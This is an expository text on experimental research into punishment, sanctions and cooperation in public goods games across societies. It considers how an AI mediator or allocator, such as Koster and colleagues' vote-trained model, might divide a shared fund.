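Punishment can also raise contributions when contributing makes the group worse off. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that each unit contributed paid only 0.2 to each of the four players. The group got back only 0.8 for every unit, so it did best if nobody contributed.

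Without punishment, people soon worked this out and contributed an average of 0.7 units a round, compared with 3.4 with punishment. Each unit contributed lost a fifth of its value, so the additional 2.7 units a round left the average player 10.8 units worse off over 20 rounds, not counting anything spent on or lost to punishment. As in the ordinary game, high contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it.

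The researchers then showed the game to new participants and paid them for guessing correctly how most others would judge each contribution. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. They may have applied the rule that everyone should contribute, which makes sense in almost every other setting. Abbink and colleagues can't rule out that some people approved of generosity regardless of what others thought. Either way, the punishers made their groups poorer by enforcing what seemed right.

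An AI mediator that learned whom to penalise by imitating these players would learn to enforce wasteful contributions. A mediator that aimed only to maximise the group's earnings would tell people to stop contributing, which they might see as rewarding selfishness.

### Leaving punishment to an authority

The closest human precedent for an AI that penalises free riders is a central sanction, imposed by an authority or a fixed rule rather than by fellow members. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) gave eight groups of five people both kinds of sanction. In each round, players could contribute €0.50 to a shared fund, contribute nothing, or sit out for a guaranteed €0.40. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 3.1 and divided it among the players who had not sat out.

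Before seeing the contributions, players could pay €0.50 for "police", who fined every free rider €1 for each person who had paid. After seeing the contributions, players could also punish free riders directly, paying €0.50 to take €1 from each. Unlike direct punishment, the police therefore cost money even when everyone contributed.

For ten rounds, players used the police only slightly more than direct punishment. Then the rules changed so that people who contributed but didn't support punishment could be fined the same as free riders. In the last ten rounds, a majority paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and direct punishment almost disappeared.

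Despite the paper's title, it is hard to tell how much this reflected a preference. The arrangement was stable partly because, once the other four members were paying for the police, anyone who refused would save €0.50 but owe €4 in fines.

Paying for the police was also wasteful. If everyone else contributed, a free rider kept €0.50 and gave up €0.31 from the fund, a gain of €0.19. One person paying for the police would have been enough to deter free riding. When all five paid, each could earn at most €0.55 a round, compared with €1.05 if everyone had contributed without any police. In separate groups where the police were the only option, average earnings were about €0.51 when the fines also applied to people who didn't pay for the police. But the researchers had set the prices to match a mathematical model, and cheaper police would have wasted less.

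An AI allocator can penalise someone without destroying any money. With three contributors and one free rider in the 20-token game, the fund pays out 96 tokens, and an equal split gives everyone 24. The allocator could withhold slightly more than 12 tokens from the free rider, enough to make free riding unprofitable, and share them among the other three. Each of them would then earn about 28 instead of 24, and the group's total would stay at 116. Under peer punishment, taking that much from the free rider would destroy more than 16 tokens, including what the punishers paid.

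People can come to accept sanctions, even if they are reluctant at first. In a 2006 experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants choose repeatedly between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Participants initially hesitated to join the group with sanctions, but the whole population gradually moved there and cooperated strongly. Members of that group sanctioned one another, however, so the experiment doesn't show that people would let a machine do it. They could also see how both groups were doing and leave whenever they liked, which people often can't do when an authority fines them.

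### What makes a penalty work

A small penalty can be enough if it targets the right person. Traulsen and colleagues mention a proposal by Andreoni and Gee to penalise only the person who falls furthest short. Suppose four players give 20, 20, 15 and 10 tokens. The lowest contributor could escape the penalty by giving 16, at a net cost of 3.6 tokens, so a fine of 4 would make that worthwhile. The player who gave 15 would then be the lowest and face a similar choice. If everyone anticipates this and cares about money, contributions rise to 20 and nobody pays a fine.

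For this to work, players must know the rule and trust the authority to apply it the same way every time. They must also agree on what counts as giving the least.

A fine that is too small can be worse than none. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* describes a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which more parents collected their children late after a day-care centre introduced a small fine for lateness. A common interpretation is that parents saw the fine as the price of extra childcare and no longer felt they were imposing on the staff.

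Small fines were important in many of the communities that Elinor Ostrom studied. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some for centuries. In those that lasted, people who broke the rules typically faced graduated sanctions, which started low and rose for serious or repeated offences. This comparison can't prove that graduated sanctions made the systems last, but the pattern appeared in places as different as Swiss alpine pastures and Spanish irrigation canals.

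A first fine can help sustain cooperation even if it is smaller than the gain from cheating, though the deterrence condition alone would predict no effect. Many of the people who receive one are probably conditional cooperators who slipped or thought that everyone else was cheating. A small fine shows them that others are watching and that the rule still holds, without antagonizing people who were willing to cooperate. The group can save larger fines for those who keep cheating. A free rider who knows that penalties will escalate also has to consider the later fines, as long as they expect to stay in the group.

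Most of these communities also did their own monitoring, or hired guards who answered to them. On some Spanish canals, farmers took turns drawing water, so the farmer waiting next in line could see if the current one took too long. Monitoring this way took little effort and let people see for themselves that their neighbours were following the rules.

An AI that sees every contribution could monitor a group with almost no effort from its members. But if it imposes penalties privately, a conditional cooperator can't tell whether free riders are being punished, and someone who is penalized unfairly can't show the others what happened. Publishing each penalty and the reason for it would help with both problems, but would also expose the people named to the group's anger. Members may accept the penalties more readily if they chose the rule themselves.

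## How differently do societies punish?

Most early experiments on punishment took place in Western Europe and the United States, where the option to punish had always raised contributions in groups that stayed together. Herrmann and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,120 students in 16 participant pools across 15 countries. In five pools, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions.

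### One game in 16 cities

The researchers kept conditions as similar as they could. The participants were all undergraduates of similar age and class background, and they usually didn't know one another. Groups of four played ten rounds of the 20-token game without punishment and ten rounds with it. As usual, each token a player spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target.

The table gives each pool's average contribution in tokens.

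| Participant pool | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
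| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

When nobody could punish, students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston. With punishment, Boston's contributions nearly doubled and Muscat's stayed the same. Melbourne's contributions were the lowest without punishment and increased the most with it. Across all 16 pools, the rank correlation between contributions without punishment and with it is about 0.3. An AI mediator that had only watched these students play without punishment could not have predicted reliably which pools would contribute a lot with it.

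Punishment stopped contributions from falling over the ten rounds, as they did almost everywhere without it. Contributions held steady or rose in every pool when punishment was available, but they stayed low in some, averaging less than 6 tokens in Athens.

### Punishing people who contribute

Herrmann and colleagues found that the pools differed only weakly in how much students punished people who gave less than the punisher (*p* = 0.059). But the pools differed greatly in antisocial punishment, which is punishment of people who gave at least as much as the punisher. In some pools, students punished both groups equally harshly. The more antisocial punishment a pool had, the less its students contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90) and the less they gained from having the option to punish (−0.76).

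The definition of antisocial punishment covers some acts that few people would call antisocial. Suppose four members give 0, 4, 6 and 20 tokens. If the member who gave 4 punishes the one who gave 6, that counts as antisocial, even though the target gave less than the group's average of 7.5 and the punisher may only want them to give more. But the results don't seem to depend on this definition. In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2024) describes a reanalysis in which Fu and Putterman counted only punishment of people who gave more than the group average and found similar results.

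Using the same data, Andrews also found that students who gave more were not punished more in any city. They were generally punished less, although in Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relationship between giving and punishment. These groups therefore did not prefer free riders. The penalties in Riyadh and Muscat had little to do with what students gave, so they may have felt much like the random fines in Salahshour and colleagues' experiment.

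A minority of students were responsible for the antisocial punishment. *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment* (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2020) used a statistical model to sort the students into types. It found that 17.7% never punished, 52.0% punished only free riders, and 30.3% punished both free riders and contributors. None of the types punished only contributors.

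The share of antisocial punishers, the third type, varied by place. An earlier working paper (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2019), which sorted everyone into only the two punishing types, put it at 18% to 22% in the English-speaking, Protestant European and Confucian pools, and at 44% to 59% in the Arabic-speaking and Orthodox or ex-communist ones. Groups made up entirely of antisocial punishers earned 41.2% less than groups without any.

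Differences of this size between populations lead to larger differences in the share of groups with no antisocial punishers. If 20% of people are antisocial punishers, about 41% of randomly formed groups of four will have none, compared with only about 6% if half of people are.

### How antisocial punishment cancels the threat

Free riders in Boston faced far more than the four extra punishment points needed to deter them. Students there spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing each person who contributed at least 11 tokens less than they did. At that rate, a lone free rider among three full contributors would receive 8.2 points and lose 24.7 tokens. That would leave the free rider with 19.3 tokens instead of 44, which is less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing everything.

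Now suppose the free rider would face the same punishment, but contributors also receive some. The table leaves out what players spend on punishing others.

| Points a contributor receives from each of the other three | Contributor earns | Free rider earns | Advantage of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 19.3 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 19.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 | −0.8 |

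Punishment no longer deters free riding once contributors also receive about 1.4 points of it from each of the others. The free rider still loses more than half their earnings, but they would do no better by contributing. An AI allocator that often penalised contributors by mistake would weaken its deterrent in the same way.

In all but one pool, students who were punished for giving less than their group's average gave more in the next round, though the increase was statistically significant in only 11 pools. Pools with more antisocial punishment tended to have smaller increases for each point of punishment (a rank correlation of −0.87). Herrmann and colleagues suggest that low contributors had less reason to give more if they expected punishment anyway, and that students in some places may have felt less ashamed when others punished them.

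### Why punish someone for contributing?

Revenge has the most direct support as an explanation for antisocial punishment. People punished for giving little can't see who punished them, but they are likely to suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues found that the more punishment students received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they gave in the next. Seven of the 16 pools showed this clearly when analyzed separately.

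Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, studied how people enforce cooperation, using ethnographic records from 128 preindustrial societies and surveys from 272 regions in 46 countries. Revenge was more common where people held honour beliefs, under which someone who suffers a wrong loses moral standing until they respond. Where such beliefs are strong, people in a public goods game might retaliate even against a small fine from an anonymous student. This is a guess, because Otto's data don't include any such games.

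People may also punish to compete, a motive that Raihani and Bshary emphasise. Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) looked for this motive in *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, which studied 2,400 online workers, mostly in the United States and India. One player could take $0.20 from another, who could then pay $0.10 to reduce the first player's money by $0.30. Workers in the United States rarely punished a partner who had taken nothing. Workers in India punished more overall, and they punished thieves and non-thieves about equally unless the theft had left them poorer than the thief. Bone and colleagues think some people punish to end up better off relative to others. However, only 176 of the people deciding whether to punish were in India, too few to tell us much about such a large country.

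Herrmann and colleagues also mention that people in collectivist societies, where much of life takes place within close-knit networks, may treat strangers as outsiders. Antisocial punishment was higher in countries that score as more collectivist. But China and South Korea are usually considered collectivist too, and punishment raised contributions substantially in Chengdu and Seoul.

Mental load also affects how people punish, so not all of the variation is cultural. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people memorise numbers while they played. Those given longer numbers were more likely to punish antisocially, but no more or less likely to punish free riders. Tired or distracted people might therefore behave like people from a different participant pool.

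### Does low cooperation cause antisocial punishment?

Perhaps people punish whoever behaves unusually. Contributors would then risk punishment wherever contributing is rare, and low cooperation would cause antisocial punishment rather than result from it.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this, with 544 and 495 participants. Each participant played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, and could pay after each one to reduce the partner's points. The researchers programmed the partners to cooperate 60% of the time for some participants and 40% for others, and told participants beforehand what most partners would do.

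In both experiments, defectors punished cooperators slightly less when most partners defected. If people punish nonconformity, they should have punished them more. People were also far more likely to punish a defector among cooperators than a cooperator among defectors.

This makes it more plausible that antisocial punishment lowers cooperation than that low cooperation produces antisocial punishment. But the effect was small, and because partners changed every time, no one could take revenge on the same person later. Philippsen and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure to conform may be stronger in larger groups.

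Antisocial punishment can't fully explain low contributions, even if it does reduce them. Herrmann and colleagues found that the pools with the most antisocial punishment had already given less in the first round with the option to punish, before anyone had used it (a rank correlation of −0.78). These students may have expected one another to give little or punish unfairly from the start.

### Civic norms, the rule of law and trust

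Herrmann and colleagues used the World Values Survey to see whether life outside the laboratory could explain the differences. The survey asks people in many countries how justified it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they aren't entitled to, or avoid paying fares on public transport. Students from countries with stronger condemnation of these acts punished free riders more and contributors less. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law, meaning more trustworthy police, courts and contracts, also punished contributors less, but the rule of law had no clear link to how much they punished free riders.

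The researchers conclude that formal law and informal punishment support each other. Peer punishment worked worst where the courts are weak, even though we might expect people there to rely on it most.

Trust could also affect how well punishment works, in either direction. The threat of punishment might do the most good where trust is low, because people would otherwise expect others to cheat. Or it might do the most good where trust is high, because people can count on others to help enforce the rules and may see a fine as a fair reminder, not an attack. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, compared these predictions in a meta-analysis of 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. All the studies used Fehr and Gächter's design or a close variant.

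Here the effect size *d* is the difference between contributions with and without punishment, divided by the standard deviation. Trust is the estimated percentage of people in their early twenties who say that most people can be trusted. Balliet and Van Lange doubled these percentages, so the trust figures here are half the scores they report.

| Country | Estimates | Effect of punishment (*d*) | Trust |
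|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Netherlands | 6 | 1.76 | 53% |
| South Korea | 1 | 1.64 | 37% |
| Italy | 1 | 1.60 | 35% |
| China | 1 | 1.23 | 49% |
| Germany | 1 | 1.14 | 41% |
| Denmark | 1 | 1.12 | 83% |
| Switzerland | 10 | 1.04 | 62% |
| Israel | 4 | 1.03 | 25% |
| United States | 15 | 0.81 | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Belarus | 1 | 0.55 | 24% |
| Turkey | 1 | 0.33 | 4% |
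| South Africa | 1 | 0.22 | 17% |
| Ukraine | 1 | 0.08 | 30% |
| Russia | 7 | 0.03 | 28% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | −0.15 | 53% |
| Greece | 1 | −0.16 | 26% |

Punishment raised cooperation more where trust was higher, even after the researchers accounted for national wealth, democracy, inequality and civic norms. But trust alone explained only 11% of the variation in punishment's effect. Adding group size, the number of rounds and whether groups stayed together raised this to 38%. Punishment had no effect on cooperation in Saudi Arabia, even though trust is as high there as in the Netherlands. It had one of its weaker effects in Turkey, which has the strongest civic norms of any country in the analysis.

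The average effect across all studies was 0.77, which is probably too high. Small studies tended to report larger effects, and studies that found no effect seemed to be missing, both of which are signs of publication bias. When Balliet and Van Lange estimated what 12 missing studies would have found and added them, the average fell to 0.57.

Some of the gaps between countries also come from differences between the games. Six of Russia's seven estimates are from games that people played only once, which gives the threat of punishment little time to take effect. Russian effects in those games ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, compared with about 0.3 in two similar Swiss samples. In Herrmann's ten-round games, the effect was 0.39 in Russia and between 1.2 and 1.9 in the two Swiss pools. Punishment had a larger effect in Switzerland in both comparisons, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the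 game.

The meta-analysis is less independent of the 16-pool experiment than its size suggests, because for ten of its 18 countries the only estimate comes from Herrmann and colleagues' students. Both analyses may also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat groups or studies as separate observations when there are only 15 to 18 countries to compare. Two groups in Athens, for example, live under the same laws, so they don't provide two separate tests of whether Greek law matters.

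### Beyond the university

Students are a narrow sample of any society. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) studied a much broader sample of 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and wage workers in Accra. Participants played an ultimatum game instead of the public goods game. One person proposed how to split a day's wage with another, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In a second game, an onlooker could give up a fifth of their own money to fine someone who had shared too little.

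People in every population punished low offers more than equal ones, but their willingness to punish varied greatly. In five populations, fewer than 15% of people rejected an offer of a tenth of the money, while in four others more than 60% did. About 28% of Hadza and Tsimane onlookers would pay to fine someone who shared nothing, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth explained little of the variation between populations.

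In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people also rejected offers of more than half, and did so more often as the offers grew. In two populations, about half of people or more rejected an offer of everything. The researchers argue that confusion is unlikely to explain this. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious of someone who seems too generous, and that this suspicion could also lead them to punish high contributors. An AI allocator that gave someone far more than an equal share might raise similar suspicion.

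Populations that punished stinginess more also gave more in a third game, in which the recipient could not refuse or retaliate. Punishment and generosity therefore seem to be linked across societies, much as punishment and trust are in Balliet and Van Lange's analysis, but neither study can show which comes first.

### Can a participant pool stand for a culture?

Melbourne's pool had 40 students, or ten groups. A few groups with persistent antisocial punishers could have changed its average considerably, and ten groups at one university are not enough to tell how Australians in general would behave. Switzerland was the only country with two pools, and their contributions with punishment were close, at 16.2 and 16.7 tokens. However, one pair of cities is weak evidence that pools represent their countries.

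Groups also differed within the same city, where each additional point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower. Herrmann and colleagues could explain 60% of the variation between groups from their first-round contributions and their punishment. Adding the group's participant pool raised this to only 67%. For an AI mediator, observing how a group punishes may therefore be more useful than knowing where its members live.

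Replications have had mixed results. Weber and colleagues found similar peer punishment among participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey, but their game was played only once, so cycles of revenge could not develop. Gürerk and colleagues' finding that people gradually move to groups with sanctions has replicated well in Europe. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated that experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. According to *Examining how cooperation benefits from peer-punishment* (2023), a news summary of the study, the results were weaker than the original in two locations but still favoured sanctions. We can't infer from these results whether people in Riyadh or Muscat would make the same choice.

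Even within one city, punishment can fail in one game and succeed in another. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) had students in Valencia, Spain, play two games for 20 rounds without punishment and 20 with it. In the ordinary public goods game, punishment helped little and antisocial punishment was common, as in Athens and Istanbul. Punishment succeeded in the other game, where the group's earnings from the fund depended only on its lowest contribution, much as a flood wall protects a town only up to its lowest point.

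In that game, punishment raised contributions substantially, students used it less, and antisocial punishment was rare. Someone who gives less than the others gains nothing from the others' extra contributions, so a low contribution is more likely to reflect caution than greed. Low contributors who were punished gave more instead of retaliating, which raised the whole group's earnings.

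## Do societies differ in willingness to cooperate, or in what people expect of others?

In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, students in Boston may have given more than students in Istanbul because they were more willing to cooperate, or only because they expected one another to give more. An AI mediator could change people's expectations by showing them what others give. Changing their preferences would be slower, since parents pass these on to their children, and more controversial, as Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues point out in *At the Root of the North-South Cooperation Gap in Italy* (2019).

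### One game in four countries

Weber and colleagues measured willingness and expectations separately in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. They recruited 388 students, at one university in each country, and analysed the 360 who were citizens of the country where they studied.

The students played the usual four-player, 20-token game, but only once. Each chose a contribution, filled in the 21-row table, and guessed the others' average contribution, with a small payment for accuracy. They then played one round with punishment, in new groups and without knowing the results of the first game. The table gives averages in tokens.

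| | Students | Expected others to give | Gave | Gave when others could punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 106 | 8.88 | 7.10 | 8.06 |
| United Kingdom | 88 | 8.72 | 7.88 | 10.39 |
| Morocco | 80 | 6.22 | 4.63 | 5.36 |
| Turkey | 86 | 8.38 | 5.65 | 5.47 |

Without punishment, the American and British students together gave about 7.5 tokens on average, and the Moroccan and Turkish students about 5.2.

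Half of the students were conditional cooperators, and this share did not differ significantly between the countries. But in their tables, the American and British students gave another 0.44 tokens on average for every extra token that the others gave, compared with 0.29 for the Moroccan and Turkish students. This matters little when contributions are low. The estimates imply a difference between the two pairs of countries of about 0.6 tokens if the others give 8, and about 1.8 if they give 16. In the experiment, the others' average was 11 or less in 91% of cases.

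Expectations differed mainly because Moroccan students were pessimistic. Turkish students expected about as much as American students did, but gave almost 1.5 tokens less. Pessimism may therefore explain much of the low giving in Morocco, but it can't explain the low giving in Turkey.

The participants in each country were students from a single university, which in Morocco was an agricultural college. Weber and colleagues estimate that a representative sample would need about 1,000 people per country. The stakes were also modest. American students earned about $14 on average for a 90-minute session, and people might behave differently with a season's income at risk.

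### How much do expectations explain?

Weber and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how much each factor contributed to the gap. They first predicted what American and British students would give, based on those students' own beliefs and contribution tables. They then replaced the beliefs with those of Moroccan and Turkish students, and then replaced the tables as well. Any part of the gap that remained was unexplained.

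| Share of the gap due to | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about others | 37% | 38% |
| Attitudes (the tables) | 14% | 5% |
| Neither | 49% | 57% |

Beliefs were the largest measured cause of the differences in cooperation in both games. But about half the gap remains unexplained, so the researchers' conclusion that beliefs mostly explain it is too strong.

Even the 37% may overstate what an AI mediator could achieve by changing beliefs. The simulation added 0.195 tokens for every token a student expected, regardless of what was in their table. That figure is a correlation, so it may exaggerate the effect of beliefs, as the correlation among Frey and Meier's student donors probably did.

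### Why was there so little antisocial punishment?

The option to punish raised contributions significantly in the United States and the United Kingdom, but not in Morocco or Turkey. Yet students in the two pairs of countries punished free riders about equally, and differed more in how much punishment they expected. Moroccan students expected less punishment for free riding than students in the other three countries. American and British students overestimated the punishment they would receive from another group member in 40% and 44% of cases respectively, compared with 22% for Moroccan students.

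When punishment was possible, American and British students gave amounts closer to what they expected from the others, probably because giving less now seemed risky. The threat did not work by making people more optimistic. Only the British students expected noticeably more of the others, and even that increase could be due to chance.

Herrmann and colleagues found far more antisocial punishment in their Turkish and Arabic-speaking participant pools than in their British and American ones, so Weber and colleagues expected the same pattern. Instead, Weber and colleagues found almost none in Morocco and Turkey, and slightly more in the United States and the United Kingdom.

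Revenge may explain part of the difference, because Herrmann's students could take revenge, while Weber's punished once and never met again. But it can't be the only cause, because Gächter and Herrmann also ran one-shot games and found antisocial punishment in Russia but hardly any in Switzerland.

The choice of countries may also matter. The four-country study did not include Russia, and Morocco may differ from Oman and Saudi Arabia, where Herrmann's Arabic-speaking participants were. But this doesn't explain the different results for Turkey, because both studies recruited students in Istanbul.

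Punishment was also less effective in the four-country study, where each token spent on punishment took 2 from the target instead of 3. Someone who punished to get ahead of another player therefore gained 1 token on them for each token spent, instead of 2. A free rider also had to expect more than six punishment points, instead of more than four, before contributing everything became the better choice. Neither study tested whether this difference changes how much people punish contributors.

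Revenge seems the best explanation for the Turkish results, but the comparison is weak because Weber's students did not punish often. A stronger test would have the same students play both one-shot and repeated games, with punishment at the same price. If revenge is the main cause, the case for having an AI mediator control punishment instead of members is strongest in groups that stay together.

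### Similar attitudes elsewhere

Other studies have found conditional cooperation outside the West. According to Weber and colleagues, Herrmann and Thöni found that students in four Russian participant pools were similar to one another and to Swiss students. *Conditional Cooperation and Disclosure in Developing Countries* (Martinsson, Pham-Khanh and Villegas-Palacio, 2012) used the same kind of contribution table in Colombia and Vietnam. The mix of types was similar in both countries and resembled earlier results from richer countries, except for the share of free riders.

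Weber and colleagues compared 20 samples from Western, rich and democratic societies with five from elsewhere. Conditional cooperators made up 59% of people in the first group and 51% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Free riders made up 21% of the first group and 12% of the second. Five samples are too few to show that free riders are rarer outside the West, but these figures don't support the idea that some societies cooperate less because they have more free riders.

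People's expectations may instead reflect their experience of their society. In the World Values Survey, 5% of people in the United Kingdom and 6% in the United States believed that most people were trying to take advantage of them, compared with 14% in Turkey and 20% in Morocco. Across 58 countries, this belief was less common where the rule of law was stronger (a rank correlation of −0.38).

*Inequality, corruption and cooperation* reports related evidence from non-students, in a public goods experiment with more than 1,300 people across rural Vietnam. The researchers randomly gave some players more to start with than others. Inequality lowered total contributions, and lowered them more where people had more exposure to local corruption. In those places, people in unequal groups also expected less of one another. So people's expectations can depend on the makeup of their group as well as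 on their society.

### Northern and southern Italy

Comparing regions of one country avoids some problems of comparing countries, since people share a national language and government. In *Amoral Familism, Social Capital, or Trust?*, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2016) found that a representative sample of northern Italians cooperated more than southern Italians facing the same incentives. Differences in risk tolerance did not explain the gap.

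Their 2019 study looked for the cause among University of Bologna students from across Italy. In the first experiment, 134 students filled in contribution tables. Conditional cooperators made up 62% of the northerners and 70% of the southerners, and free riders 17% and 9%. Neither group was clearly more willing to cooperate. The southerners' ordinary contributions were slightly higher, at 10.7 tokens compared with 10.1, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

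In the second experiment, 290 other students guessed how much people had given in two sessions of the earlier study, one in Cuneo in the north and one in Crotone in the south. On average, they guessed 10.0 tokens for Cuneo and 8.9 for Crotone. Students from both regions expected the southerners to give less, by about the same amount.

These students had all chosen to study in Bologna, so the southerners among them may be unusual. Bigoni and colleagues cite evidence against this from the southern region of Calabria, where students who left for universities further north were about as conditionally cooperative as those who stayed.

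The second experiment also measured betrayal aversion, which means disliking a loss more when another person's choice causes it than when bad luck does. Players could take a safe 10 tokens or let a partner choose between 15 tokens each and a split of 22 for the partner and 8 for the player. Each player stated how likely the equal split had to be before they would take the risk. Someone who cared only about average earnings would require about 29%. Southerners required 62% when a person made the choice, but only 49% when chance did. Northerners required 61% and 58%, respectively.

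The difference between the regions was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that southerners are more averse to betrayal. But people who fear betrayal might hold back even if they were fairly optimistic about others, and an AI mediator could help them more by protecting them from losses than by telling them what others give.

*Can shared identity reduce trust?* reports a survey experiment with 2,405 Italians that supports the importance of expectations, although its results varied between methods. Northerners and southerners did not differ when they did not know where their partner came from. But southerners expected less trustworthy behaviour when they learned that their partner was also a southerner. An AI mediator that told people where the other members came from could therefore make a pessimistic group more pessimistic.

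### What higher expectations could achieve

Even if two societies differed only in their expectations, one could give twice as much as the other for many rounds. Suppose everyone in both societies gives 90% of what they expect the others to give, and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. People in one society start out expecting 16 tokens, and people in the other expect 8. By the fifth round, they give about 9.4 and 4.7 tokens, respectively.

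If an AI mediator convinced the pessimistic society to expect 16 tokens at the start, contributions in every round would be twice what they would have been without the AI. But they would still fall by 10% a round, so the AI would only delay the decline by six or seven rounds.

A difference in attitudes, by contrast, starts small and grows. The last row of this table adds a society whose members are just as optimistic at the start but give only 80% of what they expect others to give.

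| Starting expectation | Share of expectation given | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 90% | 14.4 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 90% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 80% | 12.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 |

In a one-shot experiment, if both started with the same expectations, the society that gives 80% would look almost as cooperative as the one that gives 90%. By the tenth round, the 80% society would give less than the society whose initial expectations were half as high. The four-country study could therefore understate how much attitudes matter in lasting groups. The Moroccan and Turkish students responded less to each extra token from others, which made little difference in one round but might make a large difference over ten.

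Raising expectations honestly could also be difficult. In the first game, students in all four countries overestimated what the others would give, by 0.8 tokens in the United Kingdom and up to 2.6 in Turkey. An AI that truthfully told them the others' average would have lowered their expectations. It could report a true but higher figure from another group, much as Frey and Meier did, but in a repeated game people would soon see that their own group gave less. To keep expectations higher, a mediator would probably have to raise contributions first, for example by changing how it divides the fund.

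## How does an AI learn to share out a public fund, and what rule did it find?

The allocator of a public fund can make contributing profitable, whatever people expect of one another. Koster and colleagues trained one in 2022 by having it compete for players' votes. Their neural networks were tiny by today's standards, but later research on learned allocators still builds on their method.

In their version of the public goods game, one player receives 10 coins in every round, and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. The fund grows by 60%. The allocator must pay out all of it, so it can penalise one player only by paying the others more.

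### Three rules to beat

Koster and colleagues compared their AI with three simple rules for dividing the fund. The "strict egalitarian" rule gives every player an equal share. The "libertarian" rule sets shares according to how many coins each player contributed, and the "liberal egalitarian" rule sets them according to what fraction of their own coins each player contributed.

The table shows what the fund pays when the rich player has 10 coins and the others have 2 each.

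| | Equal shares | By contribution | By fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone gives everything** | | | |
| Rich player receives | 6.4 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Each of the others receives | 6.4 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| **Only the other three give** | | | |
| Rich player receives | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the others receives | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A rich player who gives nothing keeps 10 coins. If the others give everything, equal shares bring that player's total to 12.4 coins, compared with 6.4 for giving everything. Under shares by contribution, the rich player ends up with 10 coins for giving nothing and 16 for giving everything. This removes the temptation to free ride, but a rich player who gives everything still ends up with five times as much as anyone else.

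Shares by fraction treat the poorer players better but don't give the rich player enough reason to contribute. Free riding earns the rich player 10 coins, and giving everything earns only 6.4. This problem shrinks as the others become richer. If the other three have *e* coins each and everyone gives everything, each player receives:

1.6 × (10 + 3*e*) / 4 = 4 + 1.2*e*

That is more than the 10 coins the rich player could keep only if *e* is above 5.

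In an experiment with 756 people, behaviour roughly followed this arithmetic. When the fund was split equally, contributions fell over the ten rounds. When it was split by how much each player contributed, rich players gave more as the game went on. When it was split by the fraction of their money each player contributed, poorer players quickly learned to give, but rich players' contributions stayed flat in unequal groups and were lower when the other players had less.

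### Training on virtual players

The allocator needed millions of practice games, too many to play with people. So Koster and colleagues first collected 4,809 ten-round games from pilot participants, who played under various rules and endowments. They used these games to train virtual players, neural networks that imitate people.

In each round, a virtual player's network received the number of coins each of the four players had, how many they had just given, and what the fund had paid them. It could also use information from earlier rounds. It then produced a probability for each possible contribution, from 0 to 10 coins. Training adjusted the network so that these probabilities matched what people actually gave next as closely as possible. The researchers then checked the predictions against the choices of 384 new people.

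The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much the fund had paid them relative to their endowment. The researchers therefore set the probability of voting for rule A over rule B at:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (*R*_A − *R*_B)))

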